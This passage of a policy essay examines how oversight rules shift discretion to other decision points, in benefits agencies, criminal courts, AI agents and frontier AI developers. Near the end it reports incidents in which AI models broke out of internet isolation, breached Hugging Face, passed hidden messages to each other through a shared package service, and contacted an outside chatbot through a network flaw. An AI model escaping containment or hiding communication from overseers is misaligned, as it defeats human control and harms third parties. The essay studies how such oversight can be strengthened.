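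Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and related systems to see how much of this replacement is visible to outsiders. The documents included 46 research papers, technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document shows | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent does | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
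| Where checkpoints come | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation of the work | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| How someone can challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three of the rows add up to 62 because Shi and DiFranzo judged that the question did not apply to one document.)

The standards for "clearly" were fairly strict. A checkpoint had to come before the action that mattered, so a general promise to keep a human involved counted only as partial. Validation had to come from something other than the part of the system that did the work, or from different evidence, so asking the same model to check its own answer wasn't enough. The numbers in the "partly" column are high because most documents mentioned review or repair but did not explain how it worked.

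These counts cover only what is public, and a company may have excellent checkpoints that it doesn't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding, with no second coder to check its consistency. None of the 46 papers clearly described how to challenge an agent's action, which is unsurprising because most had other purposes. But the pattern was the same in the 17 other documents, of which 11 clearly described tools and only one clearly described checkpoints. The only document that clearly covered challenges was about designing AI that people can contest, not about a working agent.

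The missing information matters most to people who never chose to use an agent. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The airline may have a complete record of the software's commands, but that doesn't help a passenger who doesn't know that an agent acted or whom to ask for a correction. As in the disability claims Talbert describes, a detailed file can leave out what someone needs to contest the result.

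Even when a person approves an agent's actions, the timing of the approval requests affects what that person can judge. Suppose the housing office now uses an agent that reads each application, searches court records, fills in the form and sends the decision letter. It handles 50 applications a day and takes 12 steps on each. The caseworker has 50 minutes a day to supervise it.

| When the agent asks for approval | Requests a day | Time for each |
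|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 600 | 5 seconds |
| Before sending each letter | 50 | 1 minute |

Whoever decides when the caseworker reviews the agent's work controls much of the caseworker's influence. If the agent asks before every step, the caseworker will see it record the landlord's threat to change the locks as "no formal notice". But that request is one of 600, and the caseworker has five seconds for it, which is too short to consider whether the label is fair. If the agent asks only before it sends the letter, the caseworker has a minute to think but may see only a summary that leaves out the threat. If the agent sends the letter first and the caseworker checks a log that evening, the tenant has already received the refusal.

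Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents for long periods can develop "approval fatigue" from repeatedly approving requests, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. A programmer who approves a plan on that basis leaves the agent to make any choices that come up later. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to take over.

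The cited evidence on agents comes mostly from users' own accounts and research on how people work, so it shows that approval fatigue occurs but not how common it is. Counting how often people approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions would help, but these counts, like counts of overrides, can't show whether anyone was paying attention. An interruption can also come too late to prevent anything.

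Mitchell and colleagues warn that users' approvals can also influence how later models behave. Developers can use people's interactions with agents as training data. If they treat each approval as a sign that the agent acted well, a tired user who clicks "approve" without reading is in effect labeling data for the next model.

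## When frontier AI developers are regulated, who decides whether a limit has been reached?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also work under limits. They set some themselves and governments set others, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed one that rival companies would share. These limits have no effect until somebody decides that a model has reached them. Whoever decides may have more influence than the people who wrote the limit, especially if nobody else can check the decision.

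### A threshold that the developer interprets

Several developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities in advance and say how test results will affect decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training make and use biological weapons. A framework restricts the managers who want to launch a model, but it also gives a lot of influence to whoever designs the tests and interprets the results.

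The Forum describes one kind of test in which novices attempt a simulated version of an attack's main steps, with or without a model's help. Suppose nine of 20 novices succeed with the model and five of 20 succeed without it. The success rate rises from 25% to 45%, but with so few people the model's true effect could plausibly be anything from a 9-point fall to a 49-point rise. The developer can go ahead with the launch if it promised to act once tests *show* that the model gives novices substantial help, but has to stop if it promised to act unless tests *rule out* such help.

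Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 met the lower threshold but not the higher. In November it judged that a later version, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the higher threshold either. Anthropic trained the model, wrote the threshold and judged whether the model met it, whereas federal prosecutors at least couldn't choose where the 280-gram line fell.

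The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. His agreement is some evidence for the judgement because he isn't easily satisfied. For example, he headed his discussion of one of Anthropic's threat models for autonomy "We Are Being Gaslit Here". But he reviewed only the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests, and did not repeat the experiments. The card also covers a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator, in a separate part from the biology findings.

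The gentic.news article argues that thresholds set at the most dangerous level bias developers towards finding that they have not been crossed. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that uncertain evidence would count in favour of caution. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against the bias. The article reports that Anthropic deployed protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. In 2025, it had activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 while unsure whether the model required them. In both cases, though, the company was free to resolve the doubt in favour of weaker protections.

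Anthropic also controls how strict the protections are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many of them were harmless. Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, but someone who followed only the threshold findings would have missed it.

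So discretion in these cases has mostly stayed inside one company, though some has passed from the managers who launch models to the people who evaluate them. The company publishes its reasons, so outsiders can probably see more of how it decides than they could when managers simply chose a launch date.

### Voluntary review and export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the US government examine their most capable models before release. Lawfare reported that the drafters had cut the period of access from 90 days to 30 after objections that included a fear of introducing licensing indirectly. The signed order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer conceded less than it seemed to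 because, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from a statute, and the order invoked none.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the two models on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to them, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the whole public lost access. The government lifted the controls at the end of June after weeks of negotiation.

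OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. It launched the model broadly only after officials approved the launch in July.

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He doesn't regard OpenAI's agreement to the government's request as voluntary, because OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

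CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating who could have access to the newest models. One person said that future releases of this kind would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official rejected this description, saying that the government does not approve releases, that companies can choose whether to take part in testing, and that they alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

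Conner's argument is stronger. OpenAI changed a launch it had already planned, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called the change "bad news". But OpenAI may also have thought the government's security concerns were reasonable, which would make the request less like an order. The best evidence for the government's position would be a developer that declined such a request, launched anyway and suffered no consequences.

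Conner works for a think tank that often criticises Trump, but others with different politics shared the concern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as disguised compulsory licensing. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout praised the order for treating AI as a security issue without requiring a permit for every model, but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

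The choice of when to release a model, and to whom, has moved at least partly from developers to federal officials. After the order ruled out licensing, officials used export controls to get a similar result, much as a prosecutor can reach the same sentence through a different charge. This appears to fit the hydraulic thesis, but nothing shows that officials turned to export controls because licensing was closed to them. The disclaimer about licensing covered only what that section of the order authorised, and officials could have used export controls even if Trump had never signed the order.

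Outsiders can see very little of how officials now make these choices. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned in June that the benchmarks for deciding which models the framework covers would be classified and might never become public. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. He doesn't suggest that this has happened, only that it could happen in secret.

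Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a test for dangerous hacking skills might help people evade it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping such tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and court review, and possibly to a congressional override.

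### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that companies should agree on these limits together and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

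Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it always gives a probability of one in two to the fragment of text that comes next, and a perplexity of 4 if that probability is always one in four. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2 and 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. Better models have a lower loss, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss.

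Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

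| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own index. An outside reading of OpenAI's data suggests the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were almost three years apart. A limit based on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

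Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number through the way they organise training or format the test. Mowshowitz adds that models divide text into fragments differently. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 200, and the agreed minimum is 0.90 per fragment. With 250 fragments, the average loss is 0.80 and the model has crossed the limit. With 200 longer fragments, the average is 1.00 and the model is within the limit, though it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick, but it wouldn't settle which text to use. At present each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks companies can compare only their trends.

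His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The Google training run in the last section is one reason to take him seriously, because its rewards made unreported shortcuts more common.

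This would shift effort more than discretion, because the same developer would reach the same capability by another route and nobody else would gain a choice. It is only a prediction, since companies have not yet adopted the limit, but the other route clearly exists. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

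Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would now restrict something important. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. This would make the limit harder to escape by switching methods, but someone would have to choose and interpret the tests, as with the biology thresholds.

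Discretion enters OpenAI's proposal mainly through the condition for crossing a limit. Under Pachocki's plan, companies could cross one once their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Loss is a number, but judging whether monitoring is good enough could involve a lot of interpretation. The two executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Without an outside checker, each developer would decide whether its own monitoring was good enough.

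### What outsiders will be able to check

State legislators have begun to require more openness from AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report a critical incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

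Publishing a restriction can quickly lead a developer to change it. In June, Willison, a programmer and blogger, drew attention to a passage in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said that when users asked for help building frontier models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling them. In other restricted areas, such as biology, users could see that a weaker model had taken over. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, after strong objections, Anthropic dropped the hidden restriction within 48 hours. But critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan, and the restriction affected AI developers, who are more likely than most people to read a system card.

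Incident reports depend on the developer noticing an event and deciding that it qualifies, much as New York employers decide whether the hiring law covers them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reports combined with a power to investigate serious incidents, since otherwise officials may have only the company's account. Even a full report would come too late to show that a company had misjudged a threshold before release.

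An independent auditor could examine that judgement earlier, but the result would depend heavily on what the auditor may question. In the example of the 20 novices, an auditor who checked only whether the developer had kept its promise would approve a launch under the weaker promise. To find the weakness, the auditor would have to ask whether the promise itself was adequate. Six companies also accepted audits, internal controls and board oversight in a September accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

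Nobody can yet tell whether these measures improve developers' decisions. California's rules are less than a year old, New York's have not started and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Even with more time, researchers will struggle to use the methods that worked in the courts. Tuttle could detect steering at 280 grams because he had more than 50,000 sentences to compare. Frontier developers release only a few major models a year, so a run of "not crossed" findings wouldn't by itself show whether the tests were biased or the models were safe.

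## How should layered oversight be built and tested if judgement can move?

Public agencies, unlike frontier developers, often decide enough cases for auditors to detect displaced discretion by counting. The auditors have to look at the people a new rule doesn't restrict as well as those it does.

### A displacement ratio

One way to put a number on displacement is

displacement ratio = influence gained at other decision points ÷ influence removed at the constrained one

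Influence here means how far the choices at a decision point change outcomes. The unit can be months in prison, money or the number of claims that one person decides alone, as long as it is the same in the fraction's numerator and denominator. The influence removed is the amount the rule would take away if nobody adapted to it.

| Ratio | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The discretion disappeared, and nobody else gained any |
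| 1 | Other decision points gained as much as the constrained one lost, as the strictest hydraulic thesis predicts |
| More than 1 | Other decision points gained more than the constrained one lost |
| Less than 0 | Other decision points lost influence too |

The ratio can exceed 1 because people who gain a power may use it more than those who lost it did. It could be negative if data-entry staff stopped distorting the facts once they knew a reviewer would read some of their files.

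The rough estimates from Tuttle's data on crack sentences imply a ratio of only about 0.05 to 0.08. The Fair Sentencing Act would have cut the average sentence by 16 or 17 months if no prosecutor had adapted, but prosecutors who steered cases to 280 grams added back about one month.

### Crime that moves round the corner

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. If police concentrate on one street, burglars may simply work the next one. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a measure called the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It uses crime counts from before and after a police operation in three places: the target area, a buffer zone around it and a control area that the operation shouldn't affect. Researchers divide the target and buffer counts by the control count, which allows for wider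 trends in crime. Then

WDQ = change in the buffer zone ÷ change in the target area

If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 200, the WDQ is (10/200) ÷ (−40/200) = −0.25. The rise in the buffer zone cancels a quarter of the fall in the target area. The signs are the reverse of those in the displacement ratio, so a negative WDQ indicates displacement, and at −1 the rise cancels the whole improvement. A positive WDQ means that crime fell in the buffer zone as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

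The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* makes the WDQ the third of four calculations. Analysts first work out how much crime fell in the target area, then compare that with the change in the control area. These steps come first because an operation that didn't reduce crime can't have displaced any.

Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, says that confidence intervals cannot be calculated for the WDQ. The WDQ is a ratio, and it becomes very unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Wheeler's alternative adds the changes in the two areas, after adjusting for control areas, instead of dividing one by the other. It needs only simple counts and has a margin of error.

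Research on crime gives little support to the idea that crime always moves elsewhere when it is blocked in one place. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, combined earlier evaluations and found that crime fell on average where police concentrated. Nearby areas showed no significant change, though they tended to improve slightly. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, and found displacement in 26% of their observations and benefits spreading beyond the target in 27%. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The research organisation 3ie lists its confidence in Bowers and colleagues' review as low, and measuring crime only in the surrounding area misses crime that moves across town or changes type.

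Officials may adapt more easily than burglars. A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar street has to learn which houses are empty and which neighbours call the police, whereas a caseworker who wants a different score only has to enter different information on the same screen.

### A threshold at 0.70

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a year. Officers enter the facts, software scores each claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it is wrong, and the officer decides alone whether to pay. The agency then requires a second person to review every claim that scores 0.70 or more. Review delays payment by two weeks, and officers have a target for paying quickly. The next year, the agency receives another 10,000 claims from similar people.

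| Score | Claims before the rule | Claims after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.68 to just under 0.70 | 200 | 500 |
| Under 0.68 | 8,800 | 8,800 |

An auditor who checks only the reviewers will find that they reviewed all 700 claims above the threshold, and will report full compliance. But the rule was meant to end officers' sole control over 1,000 claims. If officers have adjusted the facts to put the other 300 just below the threshold, they have regained sole control over those claims through data entry, and the displacement ratio is 300/1,000, or 0.3.

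The WDQ for the same figures is −1, because the number of claims just below the threshold rose by as much as the number above it fell. The WDQ divides by the 300 claims that disappeared, so it suggests where they went. The displacement ratio divides by the 1,000 claims that the rule should have covered, so it shows how much of the rule's coverage the agency has lost.

Neither figure measures how much harm this did. Suppose reviewers would have stopped 100 wrong payments among the original 1,000 claims. If 60 of those were among the 300 claims that officers steered, the displacement ratio measured in wrong payments is 0.6, twice the ratio measured in claims. If officers steered only claims that they correctly judged sound, the ratio is 0, and the only effect of the steering was to spare 300 people a two-week wait.

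### Checking the 500 claims blind

Chance alone would rarely change a count of about 200 by more than 40 from one year to the next, so it can't plausibly explain a rise to 500. But the counts can't show that officers caused the rise. The contractor may have updated the software, or applicants may have started sending better documents.

To find out, auditors could give the original documents for the 500 claims to staff who don't know the first score, the name of the person who entered the facts, or why they have been given the file. The auditors would mix in the 200 claims from the same band in the year before the rule, so that the staff couldn't guess which files were under suspicion. The staff would enter the facts again, and the software would rescore each claim.

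Some claims would rise to 0.70 or more even without steering, because people make typing errors and disagree about ambiguous facts. The 200 older claims show how often this happens. If 20 of them rise, the rate is 10%.

| Claims entered again | Number | Expected to reach 0.70 if officers made only ordinary errors | Expected to reach 0.70 if officers steered 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before the rule | 200 | 20 | 20 |
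| From after the rule | 500 | 50 | 320 |

The 320 consists of the 300 steered claims and 10% of the other 200. The gap is so wide that the agency could check a random sample of 50 instead of all 500. About five claims in the sample would rise if officers had made only ordinary errors, and about 32 would rise if they had steered 300.

If only 10% rise, auditors should run the same facts through the old version of the software. Higher scores from the old version would mean the contractor's update moved the claims. If both versions give the same score, the applicants or their documents have probably changed. Tuttle similarly traced the bunching at 280 grams to prosecutors by finding the stage where it first appeared.

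Blind re-entry misses steering that happens before a document reaches the file. For example, an officer might advise an applicant to leave out a payslip, and the auditors would then enter the same incomplete facts. They would have to telephone some applicants to find this out.

### When a second checker adds little

An agency that discovered steering might add another reviewer, but this may catch fewer errors than expected if the reviewers don't work independently. If one person finds 70% of errors, a second who works independently brings the total to 91%, and a third to 97.3%. Cymek (2024) gives these figures in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but points out that people who share a task are rarely independent. They may try less hard when they know somebody else will also check, which psychologists call social loafing.

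Cymek tested this with a task that imitated reading mammograms. Sixty people searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to ignore similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a pair but could not see what their partner had marked.

People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. Two people working independently would have found about 64% between them, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. However, pairs raised more false alarms, three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

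In a second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still did better than people working alone. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews were less encouraging. In one simulation of a chemical plant, people working in pairs checked an automated system so much less that each pair together checked it no more than one person alone. In another study, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

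This matters for AI because software is often reliable enough to make checking feel pointless. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Those who followed the robot spent as long looking as those who worked alone, but by the end of the task they were finding fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

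Loafing is one of three problems that the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites. The others are common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Invented figures show how each problem could affect reviewers who find 70% of errors when working carefully and alone.

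- Loafing: if each of two reviewers tries less hard because of the other and finds only 45% of errors, together they find 70%, no more than one careful person.
- Common-mode failure: if all the reviewers read the same AI summary, and it omits the crucial fact in 20% of the cases with errors, they can never find more than 80% of the errors, however many reviewers the agency adds.
- Overcompensation: one reviewer misses 300 of 1,000 errors, and two independent reviewers miss 90. If managers then feel safe enough to automate four times as many decisions, there are 4,000 errors and the two reviewers miss 360.

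Successful early checks can also make later ones harder. People are worse at finding things they seldom see, so if three earlier checks leave only a few errors, the next reviewer may miss many of them. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Test files with known errors would keep an agency's reviewers alert in the same way.

These findings support adding a second reviewer in some circumstances. The second reviewer should normally work without seeing the first one's conclusion and, where possible, use different evidence. Neither precaution would have helped with the 500 claims just below the threshold, because those claims never reached a reviewer.

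### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, describes a working system of layered oversight. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI combines four protections. It trains models to behave as intended, which it calls alignment, and limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. It also blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors models for unusual behaviour. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

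| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic screening and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, automatic screening and later investigation |

OpenAI tightened these protections after a serious failure in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages by writing files to that service. This was a common-mode failure, because the models used the same service to get around both separations.

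OpenAI had a monitoring system that might have exposed the Hugging Face breach sooner, but it wasn't running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Somebody had to decide which models needed monitoring, and that earlier judgement made the layer useless in this case.

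The company then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as a model it calls Sol. This closed the gap but created a new threshold. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, so researchers have a reason to conclude that a borderline model falls below the line. There is no evidence that anyone has done so. An outside auditor could check for this by testing a sample of the unmonitored models, much as the benefits agency would re-enter claims from just below 0.70.

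An incident on 20 September shows how much can depend on the people who respond to an alarm. An agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. OpenAI has now automated that decision for one kind of event. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the job stops. The remaining judgement lies with whoever defines what counts as reaching the internet and sets the detector's sensitivity. This is probably an improvement, because engineers can test a detector in advance but not how a tired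 employee will react at night.

The reviews between stages leave more room for judgement. An internal safety advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The advisory group also makes the final decision when staff disagree about whether to publish an incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to set out structured evidence about risk before continuing a frontier training run, which would give reviewers written reasons to examine. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

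In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Their value as a check on discretion shifting elsewhere will depend on whether they can question which models the safeguards cover, as well as how well the safeguards work.

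Staged reviews can also shift activity between stages. If public release becomes harder, a developer can keep a powerful model in internal use, where it can still write code and do research. OpenAI considers internal deployment a large change in risk because a model at that stage can access the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. To see whether stricter release reviews were having this effect, an auditor would need to know how long models stayed at each stage and how much work they did there.

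### Where to put the next rule

These cases suggest that an agency should map every decision point before it restricts one. For the 10,000 claims, the map would include the reviewers, the officers who enter facts, the contractor who updates the software and the manager who chose 0.70. Attorney General Ashcroft's charging policy shows what can go wrong without such a map, since it gave supervisors control over reductions in charges but not over the initial charge. For AI agents, Shi and DiFranzo suggest following one action through seven steps, from the permission for it to the affected person's chance to challenge it. Nobody has compared reforms that began with a map to those that didn't, so the evidence for this advice consists of failures that a map might have prevented.

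A rule should also depend on facts instead of labels, because labels are easier to change. New York employers can avoid the city's hiring law by changing the weight they give a score, which hardly affects applicants. But when the federal sentencing guidelines relied on actual conduct instead of the charge, lawyers responded by bargaining over the facts. The approach works best when the facts come from somebody with no stake in the result. For example, the benefits agency could take an applicant's earnings directly from tax records instead of having officers type them in.

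The agency could also replace the cutoff at 0.70 with a chance of review that rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.50 to 100% at 0.90. An officer who lowered a score by 0.02 would then reduce the chance of review by only 5 percentage points, instead of avoiding review altogether. The drawback is that a claim scoring 0.70 would have only a 50% chance of review.

If some steering is still likely, the agency can demand better proof where it expects discretion to move. For instance, it could require a supporting document for any entry that lowers a score. This idea has some of the best evidence, since bunching at 280 grams fell after *Alleyne*, though most of it remained.

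### Exceptions in the open

Rules need exceptions, and officials who grant them should have to give reasons. How much this achieves depends on who reads the reasons. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation to release someone with a couple of words, and often did. Philadelphia's prosecutors needed a supervisor's written approval for exceptions, and sentences there fell, but the two policies differed in so many other ways that the approval requirement can't be the only reason.

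Requiring sign-off also gives supervisors more discretion. Nguyen and Ouss cite research that found supervisors fill the gaps when a prosecutor's office has vague policies. They also cite a study of the federal courts under Attorney General Sessions, which found that new appointments to middle-ranking posts helped increase the use of mandatory minimums. An agency that requires sign-off should therefore compare how often different supervisors approve exceptions.

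Leaving officials some open discretion may be safer than trying to remove it all. People have less reason to falsify a file when they can get the same result honestly, as Virginia's judges could by rejecting the risk score.

The benefits agency could let officers pay a high-scoring claim immediately if they recorded a reason, such as the applicant having no money for food. Auditors could count these exceptions and read a sample. If 300 claims moved from the band below 0.70 into the exceptions file, officers would be making as many choices as before, but other people could now examine them. Applicants should also be able to request an exception and appeal a refusal, or exceptions will go mainly to those officers happen to notice.

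### Who can see the whole process?

Someone also needs access to records from every stage. Without that access, the benefits agency's auditor sees 700 completed reviews and finds no problem. Joining separate records afterwards is difficult, as Starr and Rehavi found with the federal courts. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by giving each case the same number at every stage.

OpenAI's Control Room does something similar for the research stage. It connects to every research job that runs a model and can stop any of them, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. If the Control Room fails, frontier models stop producing output rather than run unchecked.

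A body with this much access has its own discretion, because it chooses which patterns to investigate and can overlook those that embarrass its managers. It is also a single point of failure. One partial solution is to let it investigate and publish findings but have others decide individual cases. Green's proposal that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it could also help, if the justification had to cover every decision point and not just the human reviewer.

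### Delay, surveillance and unusual cases

Each of these protections takes time or resources. At half an hour each, the 700 reviews would take 350 hours a year, and 700 people would wait two more weeks for their money. Re-entering a sample of 50 claims at an hour each would take 50 hours. AI developers give up computing power and time. In addition to the 20% overhead for monitoring, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for about two weeks in the summer. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the chatbot incident.

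Checks that detect steering also monitor staff. Blind re-entry would show which officers' claims most often rose above 0.70, and managers might use this to discipline people for honest disagreements. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues finding that accountability records can raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. The police officers Brayne and Christin studied responded to closer monitoring partly by obscuring the data, so heavy surveillance may encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. An agency could reduce this risk by reporting results for whole offices and naming an officer only when a pattern is too strong to be chance.

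People with unusual circumstances may suffer most. Green explains that officials need some discretion because no rule can anticipate every situation. A woman who has fled a violent partner may have left her bank statements and tenancy agreement behind. If every entry that lowers a risk score needs a document, her claim will keep its high score and wait for review, while a dishonest applicant with well-forged papers gets paid at once. An officer with the power to make an exception could help her, but only if the officer has time to listen and a supervisor is available to approve it.
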